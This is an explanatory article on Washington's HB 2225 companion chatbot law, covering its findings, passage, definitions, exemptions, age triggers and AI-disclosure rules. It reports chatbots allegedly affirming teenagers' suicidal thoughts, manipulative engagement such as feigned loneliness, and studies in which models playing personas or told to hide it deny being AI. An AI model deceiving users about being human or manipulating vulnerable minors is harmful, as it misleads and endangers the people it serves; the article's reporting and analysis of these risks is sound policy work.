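# Protections for minors in Washington State's companion chatbot law, HB 2225

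## What is HB 2225 and why was it written?

HB 2225 is a Washington State law on AI companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in ordinary language, respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user across several conversations. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Operators, the people and companies that make these chatbots available in Washington or control access to them, will have to tell users that the chatbot is not human and respond when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. Users under 18 get further safeguards against sexual content and emotional manipulation. In spring 2026, these safeguards were described as the strongest for minors in any state's companion chatbot law. Whether that was true then, and whether it still is, depends on what other states have passed.

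### Companion chatbots and the minors who use them

The state's technology agency, WaTech (2025), described companion chatbots as systems that simulate human-like relationships through conversation, memory and personalization. Memory is important because it lets the chatbot follow up on earlier conversations, unlike a customer-service bot that only answers a question about a refund. If a teenager describes a quarrel on Monday, a companion chatbot can ask about it on Tuesday in the words a worried friend might use.

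The law covers products that offer AI characters for users to talk to, such as Character.ai, as well as general assistants that many people use mainly for other things. In *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*, Nickelsburg (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples of services the law covers, and customer-service chat windows on corporate websites as an example of what it excludes.

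Surveys from 2026 show that many children have at least tried a chatbot. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's media use, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds and more than a third of the 9-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). By 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots, nearly three-quarters of children had used one, according to Chatterjee's NPR report *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Most said they turned to chatbots for homework help and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious.

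These figures count every kind of chatbot use, including a single request for help with fractions. Companionship is less common. An earlier Common Sense Media study found that about one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, including emotional support and role-played romance (Sanford, 2026, *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*). A November 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries similarly found that 33% had used AI as a companion, while 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The Gallup figure is a poor estimate for American minors, however, because many respondents were adults and young people in the United States, Canada and Britain showed the least interest in AI overall.

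Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup could not tell whether lonely people seek out AI, whether AI affects their social lives or whether other circumstances explain the link. However, about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

Survey results from Europe look similar. In early 2026, the polling firm Ipsos BVA surveyed people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, and nearly half had used a chatbot to discuss intimate or personal matters, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). People still ranked ahead of chatbots as confidants, with 68% of respondents finding it easy to discuss such matters with friends and 61% with parents.

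### The harms that the legislature named

Lawmakers set out their reasons in section 1 of the law, a list of findings. They begin with a concession: companion chatbots may offer benefits, such as accessible emotional support. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) then names three harms to which minors are especially exposed:

- emotional dependency on the chatbot
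- exposure to inappropriate or sexually explicit material
- reinforcement of harmful thoughts, including thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

According to the findings, minors face a greater risk because a chatbot may blur the line between human and artificial conversation. Lawmakers said they were treating companion chatbots separately from social media and video games because the chatbots are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy".

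The third harm, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, can happen when the chatbot agrees with whatever the user says. Constant agreement may be pleasant for a teenager complaining about school, but it is dangerous for one describing a wish to die. Representative Lisa Callan, the bill's main sponsor, described the problem as a chatbot "becoming your best friend, talking and supporting everything that you're saying", in testimony reported in HeraldNet's *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI* (2026).

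The findings state legislative concerns and cite no research. Their language is cautious ("may influence", "potentially leading to"). It did not change between the bill's filing and final passage, so the findings record what the sponsors and the governor's office believed before the first hearing.

### The deaths and lawsuits behind the bill

Lawmakers were alarmed by a series of teenage suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots. Senator Lisa Wellman, a former Apple employee who sponsored the matching bill in the Senate, pointed to lawsuits and news reports about such deaths. Sanford wrote that in some cases the chat transcripts seem to show chatbots failing to discourage suicidal thoughts and even affirming them.

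One of the lawsuits concerned a 14-year-old Character.ai user who died by suicide. According to legal filings, he had formed an intense emotional relationship with one of the company's chatbots, which told him to "please come home to me as soon as possible" shortly before his death. Character.ai agreed in January 2026 to settle the family's suit. A settlement ends a case without a court ruling on whether the product was to blame, so the relationship's part in his death remains an allegation.

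OpenAI also faced suits from families whose children had killed themselves after using its chatbot, ChatGPT. The company said it had worked with mental health professionals to improve the product. In October 2025 it had published figures showing that each week more than a million users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and roughly 560,000 showed possible signs of a mental health emergency. Each group was less than one percent of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The figures measure how many people in distress write to ChatGPT, and so how much may depend on its answers, but not how many people it has harmed.

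*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports another case, in which a Colorado girl named Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The order of events alone does not show that the chatbots caused her death. Character.ai has since entered bankruptcy, where Washington's attorney general and a bipartisan group of other states have filed a notice that raises concerns about harms to children and asks for protections in any sale of the business (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*). The notice sets out the states' concerns and is not a ruling.

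Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association, a trade group, told the House committee that lawmakers risked legislating from "rare, horrific outliers" and overlooking the complex human causes of suicide. She had a point about frequency, since a handful of lawsuits cannot establish how often chatbots make a suicidal teenager worse. But the lawsuits illustrate how a chatbot can fail, which is a fair reason to require a procedure for users in crisis. The case for restricting emotional manipulation rests more on the surveys and expert testimony, and the surveys cannot separate cause from effect.

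### How the bill passed

Ferguson requested the bill and made it one of his priorities for the 2026 session. At the signing, he said he was speaking partly as the father of teenage twins. According to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*, Callan, a Democrat from Issaquah, led a group of 31 sponsors that included only one Republican, Carolyn Eslick. The bill went from filing to signature in a little under three months.

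| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | Sponsors file the bill | |
| January 14, 2026 | House technology committee holds a public hearing | |
| February 17 | House passes the bill with amendments | 69–28 |
| March 6 | Senate passes it with further amendments | 43–5 |
| March 11 | House accepts the Senate's changes | 74–21 |
| March 24 | Ferguson signs it, as chapter 168 of the 2026 laws | |

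Support for HB 2225 extended beyond its sponsors. The roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* show that Representative Barnard and Senator Boehnke, the senior Republicans on the two committees responsible for the bill, both voted for it. Boehnke did so even though the Senate had just rejected an amendment he had proposed.

Wellman's version, SB 5984, had passed the Senate 38–11 on February 12, as PRIA's *Washington SB 5984* records, but it went no further once the House bill was moving. Keeping both bills alive probably gave leaders a choice of which to bring to a vote on a crowded floor calendar, according to a newsletter account of the hearings, The Nexus of Privacy's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*. The Senate did not hold a public hearing on HB 2225.

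Amendments made the bill stricter for minors. As filed, Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) required reminders every three hours for both minors and adults and gave three examples of manipulation. The final law requires hourly reminders for minors and gives eight examples. The filed bill's duties toward minors applied only when the operator knew a user was under 18. Lawmakers extended them to any chatbot directed to minors.

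The final law is softer than the original bill in one respect. The bill as filed required operators to prohibit manipulative techniques and prevent content that encourages self-harm. The final law requires only "reasonable measures" to do both, so an operator can comply even if a harmful message occasionally gets through.

### Supporters and critics

Governor Ferguson's adviser Beau Perschbacher told the House committee that the bill would put Washington "at the forefront of regulating AI companion chatbots", although the drafters had borrowed in part from a California law that took effect that same month. Katie Davis, co-director of the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, described to the committee "a new set of manipulative designs" that keep teenagers talking about highly personal topics. She said that some teenagers go to chatbots for help with romantic problems or to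 explore their identity.

Harris, the bluntest critic at the hearing, objected mainly to the bill's provision letting individuals sue. She argued that it would hold companies liable for human behavior they do not control and would reduce access to helpful tools without making anyone much safer. Her association said it would support targeted safeguards for high-risk uses.

Other critics accepted the bill's aim but objected to its drafting. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, registered its position on the Senate bill as "Other" rather than opposed. In written comments, CCIA (2026) criticized the bill for giving examples of "manipulative engagement techniques" without defining the term, and warned that companies unsure of their duties might restrict or end access for minors. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important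 details open-ended* (2026), the libertarian Reason Foundation also shared the goal of protecting minors but found the bill's definitions and requirements vague.

The warning about lost access was plausible because Character.ai had already removed open-ended chat for users under 18 in the United States by January 2026, well before any Washington duty could apply to it. Whether that was a loss or a success depends on how much good one thinks those conversations were doing. The company said that it was reviewing the bill and would welcome working with lawmakers. Sanford (2026), in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*, reported that lawmakers in at least 27 states introduced chatbot bills in 2026, and that companies feared having to follow slightly different rules in each state.

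Some critics wanted more regulation. Jon Pincus, who runs the Nexus of Privacy newsletter, told the House committee that the harms were "very real" and the bill was too weak. In the written version, *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he argued that a chatbot's most powerful manipulative technique is to refer to itself in the first person, which the bill did not restrict, and that a notice every three hours could not counter it. He also wanted the limits on manipulation to protect users of every age. Lawmakers shortened the interval between notices for minors, but they did not restrict first-person language, and the limits on manipulation still protect only minors.

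### The parts of the law

The final law places a few duties on operators, enforceable under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The duties take effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how they work in practice.

For users of any age, an operator must:

- disclose that the chatbot is artificial, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues
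- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human
- maintain a crisis protocol, which is a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help such as a hotline
- publish the details of that protocol and the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year.

If the operator knows that a user is under 18, or if the chatbot is directed to minors, the operator must also:

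- repeat the disclosure at least every hour
- take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue
- take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques, such as feigned loneliness when a minor tries to end a conversation.

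## Which chatbots and which minors does it cover?

HB 2225 defines companion chatbots broadly and probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, although it exempts four kinds of product. The additional safeguards for minors apply when an operator knows that a user is a minor or when a chatbot is directed to minors. These two conditions are harder to apply than the definition because lawmakers defined neither.

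### The definition

The Washington State Legislature's final text defines a companion chatbot as a system that has a natural language interface, gives adaptive and human-like responses, and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The responses can be human-like through anthropomorphic features, such as a name or professed feelings, that make software seem like a person.

The law defines "AI" as technology that uses data to train statistical models, so it doesn't cover a bot that only follows a fixed script. Almost every modern chatbot talks in ordinary language and adapts its replies to the user, so most disputes will probably be about whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship. The law does not define "relationship", but a chatbot probably needs at least some memory of earlier conversations to sustain one. It only has to be "able" to do so, so it can meet the definition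 even if a particular user has never confided in it.

The sponsors' original bill, which the Washington State Legislature received in December 2025, had a narrower definition. It covered systems that remembered earlier conversations, asked unprompted personal or emotional questions and kept up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that the House technology committee approved in January, made clear that a chatbot had to do all three to be covered. Gluck and Fryc's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) grouped the bill with New York's law, which defines chatbots by how they behave, and contrasted that approach with California's, which defines them by what they are capable of.

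Pincus told lawmakers that the part about questions left a loophole, because a developer could escape the law by having its chatbot make leading statements instead. The House closed the loophole before passing the bill in February by replacing the list of behaviors with wording close to California's.

California's definition also requires that a chatbot be capable of meeting a user's "social needs". This phrase reads more naturally as an extra condition than as an expansion of the definition, so Washington's definition, which omits it, is probably broader. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests instead that the phrase may widen California's law.

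### General assistants with memory

The definition does not depend on how a company markets its chatbot or what most people use it for. Suppose a general assistant helps a girl plan her training for a swimming trial, and she mentions that she is nervous. A week later, it asks her how the trial went. The assistant arguably meets every part of the definition, because it talks in ordinary language, responds much as a person would and has carried a personal matter from one conversation to the next.

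Pinto and Nalaschi argue in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* (2026) that HB 2225's definition could cover many common chatbots, as long as they recognize users between sessions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) similarly argues that definitions based on capability may capture assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps whose main purpose is not companionship.

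Some law firms read the definition more narrowly. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes the law as targeting chatbots that simulate emotional relationships. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) argues that the legislature wanted a narrow definition, since the exemptions repeatedly depend on emotional responses, open-ended companionship and sustained relationships. A court may well take the exemptions into account, but the definition itself does not mention emotion, and lawmakers removed the earlier reference to emotional questions. Despite its narrow reading, BakerHostetler advises companies with purely functional chatbots to consider safeguards that stop users from building an ongoing relationship with them.

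The filed bill exempted general-purpose models, the large AI systems on which many different products run, unless someone offered them as companions or they behaved like companions. The House deleted that sentence. It also removed companies that only develop a chatbot from the definition of an operator, which now covers whoever makes the chatbot available or controls access to it.

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes state chatbot laws as commonly holding whoever offers a chatbot to the public responsible for it, whichever company built the underlying model. A startup that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model would be an operator, and OpenAI would be the operator of ChatGPT. It is less clear whether OpenAI's ability to cut off the model means it would also "control access" to the startup's app.

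Some other states make it easier for general assistants to avoid coverage. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that some laws enacted in 2026 will exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes an exemption for web applications in several states' bills that could spare companies such as Meta and Google. Washington's law has no such exemption.

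### The four exemptions

A chatbot that would otherwise meet the definition is exempt if it fits one of these descriptions:

| Product | Conditions for the exemption |
|---|---|
| Business bot | It serves only business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, technical assistance or customer service. It must not both sustain a relationship and generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. |
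| Video game bot | It is a feature of a game or gaming system and replies only about the game. It cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics. |
| Voice speaker | It is a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant. It must neither sustain a relationship nor generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. |
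| Educational tool | It is a narrowly tailored tool for school or instructional settings, and its sole purpose is to support specific, curriculum-aligned learning objectives. It does not provide open-ended conversational companionship. |

The exemption for business bots is broader than the one for smart speakers. A customer-service bot can remember a shopper's past orders and stay exempt, as long as its replies are unlikely to elicit emotional responses. A smart speaker loses its exemption if it either remembers past interactions or gives replies that are likely to elicit emotional responses.

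Pinto and Nalaschi doubt that the business exemption gives companies much certainty. They point out that the condition about relationships only repeats part of the definition, so the exemption depends on whether a reply is likely to elicit an emotional response. The law does not explain what counts as emotional or how to measure it. An airline bot's apology to a stranded passenger might count. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) also says it is unclear whether the law covers customer-service systems that retain information about users and personalize replies.

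The word "only" also limits the business exemption. Many people use ChatGPT for personal advice as well as productivity, so OpenAI could not easily claim that it serves only the listed purposes. The case for excluding workplace tools is stronger. The law protects people who interact with a chatbot "for personal use", and Pinto and Nalaschi conclude that it does not cover AI that a company provides to its employees for their work.

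Whether a video game bot is exempt depends on what it is unable to discuss. A shopkeeper in a fantasy game who can only sell swords and give directions is exempt. If the shopkeeper can also talk to a player about trouble at home, the exemption doesn't apply, and the law covers the character if it meets the definition of a companion chatbot.

The speaker exemption covers only stand-alone devices, so an assistant that runs on a phone or a website does not qualify. Neither does a speaker that remembers members of the household and chats with them about their lives. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes the exemption more broadly, listing "general virtual assistants" among the products that the law excludes.

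### How the Senate narrowed the education exemption

The filed bill had no exemption for education, but the House committee added a broad one. The version the House passed still excluded "those used specifically for educational purposes and educational entities" from its definition of an operator. The wording is clumsy, but it would apparently have let a school offer its students any chatbot, even one that acted as a friend, without counting as an operator.

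In March, the Senate deleted that exclusion, exempted narrow educational tools instead, and extended the video game exemption to gaming systems and applications. FastDemocracy lists only one amendment that the Senate adopted, which came from Senator Wellman.

The exemption now depends on what the tool does, regardless of who provides it. A bot that drills students on the Spanish verbs in their syllabus should qualify. A homework helper that students can also talk to about their friends probably does not. Both the company that sells it and the school that controls access to it could be operators. Gluck likewise concludes that more interactive educational tools could still fall within the law.

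### When does an operator know that a user is a minor?

The law does not define "knows" or direct any agency to write rules that could clarify it. It also does not require companies to find out or verify a user's age, as BakerHostetler notes. A company can therefore offer a general-audience chatbot without asking users their age.

The House committee's version did define "knows". Under the Washington State Legislature's January text, the word included all information and inferences known to an operator about a person's age, from any source. The text gave three examples:

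- the age that a user provided for the account
- an age that a user stated in a chat to which the operator had a right of access
- any age that the operator assigned to a user for purposes such as advertising.

An operator did not have to begin collecting new data. The House removed this definition before it passed the bill.

Both sides in a lawsuit could cite the deletion. A company could argue that lawmakers considered a broad meaning and rejected it. A family could reply that lawmakers left the word with its ordinary meaning, which may cover the same examples. The deletion alone does not show which explanation is right.

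On a broad reading, an operator would know that a user is a minor if the user states their age in a conversation. BakerHostetler thinks this reading could also cover an indirect reference to age in a user's profile or, on sites with social features, another person's report that the user is a minor. It expects companies to argue for narrower readings in court. A narrow reading might require clear information about a particular user, such as a birth date on the account.

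The two readings differ most over information that a company holds but no employee has seen. A chatbot may process thousands of messages in which users mention their age. A family could argue that the company received this information and that its chatbot used it to write replies. The company could answer that it does not know a user's age until a person reads the message or a system flags it.

Other states' laws give the narrow reading some support. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that most companion chatbot laws also apply when a company has reason to know that a user is a minor. Washington's lawmakers did not include similar wording.

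### When is a chatbot directed to minors?

In January 2026, the House committee added the other condition, that a chatbot is "directed to minors". The duties apply to such a chatbot even if the operator does not know any user's age. Asking users to tick a box confirming they are adults would not remove the duties, although it might be evidence of the intended audience.

Gluck thinks the phrase could cover services whose features or marketing target or appeal to children. She calls its application ambiguous because the law doesn't define the phrase or authorize rules to explain it. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give a chatbot's design, advertising and actual users.

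The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule is the obvious model for deciding whether a service is directed to children. The Rule restricts the collection of personal information from children under 13, and it applies to online services directed to children and to operators with actual knowledge of a child's age. In making that decision, the Federal Trade Commission considers a service's subject matter, visual content, music, language, animated characters, activities for children and advertising, along with evidence about its actual and intended audience. A Washington court could use the same factors, though HB 2225 does not require it to.

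The federal list would work less well for teenagers. Cartoon animals and simple vocabulary help distinguish a service for 8-year-olds from one for adults, but 16-year-olds often like the same music, jokes and celebrities as 20-year-olds. On these factors, a romance chatbot popular in high schools might look like a product for young adults.

The federal rule also allows some services with a mixed audience to ask users their age and apply the protections only to those who say they are under 13. Washington's law has no equivalent, so an operator whose chatbot is directed to both teenagers and adults cannot be sure that asking users their age is enough.

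### Four cases

If a 15-year-old opens an account with a general assistant and enters a birth date that makes him 21, the operator probably does not know that he is a minor on either reading, and it has no duty to check. He still gets the safeguards for all users, including the crisis protocol, but not the hourly reminders or the limits on sexual content and romantic role-play. This could change if the operator has conflicting information, for example if its advertising system has classed him as a teenager.

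Another user has given no age but tells the chatbot that she has just started ninth grade. Most ninth graders are 14 or 15, so on the broad reading the operator has enough information to know that she is a minor. On the narrow reading it does not, unless an employee or an age-detection system has noticed the remark. The argument that the operator knows she is a minor is stronger if the chatbot stores the detail and later asks how her freshman year is going, because the product is then treating her as a high school student. The argument is weaker if she could have been describing a character in a story or asking about her daughter's homework.

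The duties toward minors would apply to the cartoon-character app under the other trigger, if the app is directed to children. Its users chat with animated animals that remember them, so it probably meets the definition of a companion chatbot. Under the federal factors, animation and advertisements in children's games would both support a finding that the app is directed to children. If a court made that finding, the operator would owe these duties even without knowing any user's age. Animation is not decisive, since many adults enjoy it, and an app with adult characters and adult marketing would be harder to classify as directed to children.

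A school tutoring bot could be covered through both triggers. Suppose a bot for high school students teaches algebra, remembers each student and will chat about anything after the lesson. The open-ended chat probably disqualifies it from the educational exemption. The bot is directed to minors, and the school already knows its students' ages. The best remaining defense may be that students are doing schoolwork and so are not interacting with the bot for "personal use", but that argument would be weak for a student who talks to it at night about a breakup.

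### The case for and against age checks

If an operator's duties depend on knowing that a user is a minor, it could reduce them by no longer asking for birth dates or by choosing not to look for signs of age in conversations. Under the narrow reading, signs the operator never read would create no duty. The "directed to minors" trigger limits this problem for products aimed at children and teenagers, but it does little for a minor who uses a chatbot built for a general audience.

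In its February testimony, the Reason Foundation predicted nearly the opposite, that the vague trigger would push companies toward age verification. It said they would either collect excessive personal information to reduce their legal risk or restrict lawful services for all users. Each prediction makes sense under a different reading of "knows". A company has a strong reason to check every user's age if a passing remark about ninth grade counts as knowledge, but a reason not to ask if only a birth date does.

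Companies could also avoid some of the problem by treating all users alike. Gluck expects that some may give everyone the hourly reminder because it is simpler than running two schedules. Treating everyone alike has a greater drawback for romantic role-play, which some adults want and which the law does not forbid for them.

The main argument against mandatory age checks is that operators would have to check adults as well as minors. A reliable check may require an identity document or a face scan. People who lack the right document, or who do not want to give it to a chatbot company, could lose access, including some who benefit from the accessible emotional support that the law's findings mention.

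Age checks were also disputed in the same session over HB 1834, a Washington bill about addictive feeds for teenagers. Its drafters replaced an explicit age-verification requirement with a duty to have "reasonably determined" that a user was not a minor. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 1834 (age verification / "child safety")* objected that the new wording would still require biometric checks in practice. The bill never reached a House floor vote, according to TVW's *2026 Edition Legislative Branch Explained Floor Debate Tech for Teens* (2026). Bills can miss a floor vote for lack of time as well as lack of votes, so this does not show that lawmakers rejected age checks.

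Colorado and, for some higher-risk features, Georgia have since required companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, as Tobey and colleagues report. California's September 2026 law lets operators either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*. Pincus's proposal to extend Washington's limits on manipulation to all users would have made age less important without requiring anyone to prove it, but it would also have restricted adults' choices.

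## What must a chatbot tell a minor about being artificial?

An operator must tell users at the start of an interaction that its chatbot is artificially generated and not human. It must repeat this notice at least every hour for users it knows are minors and at least every three hours for others. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from contradicting the notice. Recent experiments, mostly on adults, suggest that such notices do little to change how people respond to a chatbot they already know is artificial.

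### The schedule

Suppose a 15-year-old chats without a break from 8:00 to 11:20 pm, and the operator knows her age. The operator must give her a notice at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00. An adult who chats for the same period must get notices at 8:00 and 11:00. Operators may give notices more often. The hourly schedule also applies to chatbots directed to minors.

A user can move from one schedule to the other mid-chat. If the operator learns at 9:30 that a user is a minor, more than an hour has passed since the 8:00 notice. The law does not specify what the operator should do then, but the safest course would be to give a notice immediately and another at 10:30.

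The duty to give notices is stricter than most of the law's other safeguards because taking "reasonable measures" does not satisfy it. According to Pincus, the filed bill required a notice only if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, but the House committee's version removed that condition. An operator must therefore give the notices even if its users obviously know they are talking to software.

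### What the text leaves open

The notice must be "clear and conspicuous", but the law does not define the phrase or prescribe any wording. A plain sentence such as "This is an AI, not a person" would probably be enough. The operator does not have to say that the chatbot has no feelings. Pincus wrote that the committee's version also required a statement that the chatbot is not a health care professional, but the final law does not require one.

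It is less certain where the notice must appear. The law requires it at particular times, which suggests a notice that appears afresh. An operator might argue that a permanent label, which some chatbots already display, is better than an hourly notice. However, a small label may also fail the "conspicuous" test. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the labels on Character.ai and Claude are in small type, and suggested that companies may keep them unobtrusive to avoid spoiling the experience. They also noted that people stop noticing warnings they see often. The law does not specify whether a chatbot that talks aloud must speak the notice.

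The final text from the Washington State Legislature requires notices every hour during "continuous interaction" and every three hours during "continued interaction", but defines neither term. Suppose the 15-year-old puts her phone down at 8:40 and returns at 9:15. If the pause ended the interaction, she must get a notice as soon as she starts a new one. Otherwise, a notice was due at 9:00, while she was away from her phone. An operator could cover both readings by posting the notice at 9:00 and keeping it on the screen until she returns.

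It is harder to tell whether a teenager who sends one message every 20 minutes all afternoon is having one interaction or several. The law's definition of a companion chatbot refers to a relationship "across multiple interactions", so one interaction is presumably something like a single sitting, but that leaves open how long a pause has to be to end it.

An operator can comply, even late at night, by repeating that the chatbot is not human. The notice does not have to suggest taking a break or state how long the chat has lasted.

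### Role-play and claims to be human

Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked", or producing any other output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. This duty has no exception for fiction, although many people use companion chatbots to talk to fictional characters.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to play a Roman soldier, and the soldier describes his childhood in Capua. Under a strict reading of the law, this might conflict with the notice that the chatbot is artificial, because software has no childhood. A court could instead decide that a student who requested the scene and had seen the notice would not take the line as a claim about the chatbot itself.

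Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguish a system's identity, which is a fact, from the role it plays. Under their approach, a chatbot may answer "yes" to "Are you a maths tutor?" but must answer truthfully when someone asks "Are you a human?". Washington's law goes further because it also covers false claims a chatbot makes without being asked. An operator that followed their approach could still reasonably argue that it had taken the main precaution.

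Gausen and colleagues tested whether six text models would disclose that they were AI, using 20 versions of the question and different sets of instructions. As ordinary assistants, most of the models disclosed it almost every time. When given a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed it less than half the time. When the instructions forbade them to say they were AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time.

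*RealityTest* (2026), a later study from the same institute, tested 17 text models in realistic roles, including AI companions. When a user asked directly, the models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Newer models have since been released, and their rates may differ.

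The operator usually writes the instructions that give a chatbot its persona, so it has some control over whether the chatbot admits to being AI. An operator that tells its chatbot never to admit this could hardly claim to have taken reasonable measures. Adding an instruction to be honest may not be enough. When Gausen and colleagues combined such an instruction with instructions to hide the truth, the models admitted to being AI less than 25% of the time. A filter that recognizes when a user asks whether the chatbot is AI and checks the reply before the user sees it would be stronger, though users can sometimes trick filters.

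A filter would also have to deal with indirect questions. When the same institute asked 784 people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a human, they asked directly in only 31% of their responses. Other responses included "Are you married?" and "Can we video call?". If a chatbot playing a character tells a 13-year-old that it is married, she could easily conclude that it is human, even though it hasn't said so.

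### Do reminders weaken attachment?

Supporters of reminders argue that people become too attached to a chatbot when they think of it as a person, and some evidence fits this view. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 participants, found that people who saw the chatbot as a friend ended up slightly more emotionally dependent on it and socialized slightly less. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant overall effect on people's social lives after 21 days. But participants who thought of the chatbot as more human reported that it influenced their relationships with family and friends more.

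Both findings are correlations. People who are already inclined to depend on a chatbot may also be more likely to see it as a friend, in which case correcting that view would not necessarily reduce their dependence.

Experiments that change what people are told provide better evidence. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 334 German students exchange answers to eight personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers came from either an AI or a person, and the researchers varied whether they told students the partner was an AI or a human. Students who thought they were talking to an AI felt less close to it afterward, averaging 3.72 on a nine-step scale against 4.17 for the others. They also wrote shorter replies, about 182 words in total against 198. But they still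 felt closer to the partner at the end than at the beginning.

In a similar experiment, however, whether the label was "human" or "AI" made no significant difference to how close people felt. Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, showed 307 people a supposed match's answers to personal questions, all written by AI.

Both experiments compared people who were told the truth with people who were lied to. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that made the same comparison, in which participants revealed more about themselves and felt better supported when they believed the chatbot was a person. This is useful evidence for banning chatbots from claiming to be human. It is less useful for judging the 11:00 pm notice, which goes to someone who has already had the same notice three times.

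Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) came closer to testing the notice itself in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. Some saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and others saw no label. The chatbot shifted opinions by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and 12.6 without it. The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot either. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. At least 98% of participants in every group, labeled or not, knew they had been talking to an AI.

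A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including what it would argue for and that it would hide its aim. This cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points and made people feel cooler toward the chatbot, but they still wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label. A short political debate is very different from months of confiding in a companion, but the result suggests that a notice like Washington's, which only has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial, might do more if it also explained what the chatbot is trying to do.

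The best evidence on minors concerns a chatbot's whole manner of speaking. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 two written conversations in which a chatbot comforts a student whose classmates ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot says things like "I care" and "I've got your back". In the other, it is kind but more detached, and mentions that AI does not experience feelings. On a five-point scale, the children rated the detached chatbot lower for emotional closeness (2.83 against 3.62), human-likeness (3.30 against 4.03) and trust (3.64 against 3.95). Their ratings of its helpfulness were not significantly lower.

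The children were reading someone else's conversation, and the two chatbots differed in so many ways that the remark about feelings may have had very little effect. *CompanionSim* (2026) examined such remarks separately. Its American raters liked chatbots less, and were less confident in their competence, when the chatbots described themselves as AI.

None of these experiments repeated a notice every hour or measured whether minors logged off sooner. Reminders are easiest to justify for users who are confused about what they are talking to. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes a researcher saying that some users do not know chatbots are not real. An occasional reminder costs an operator almost nothing, and it could help a confused 10-year-old even if it makes no difference to most 17-year-olds.

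### Could reminders do harm?

In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that mandatory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. New York and California already required reminders at the time.

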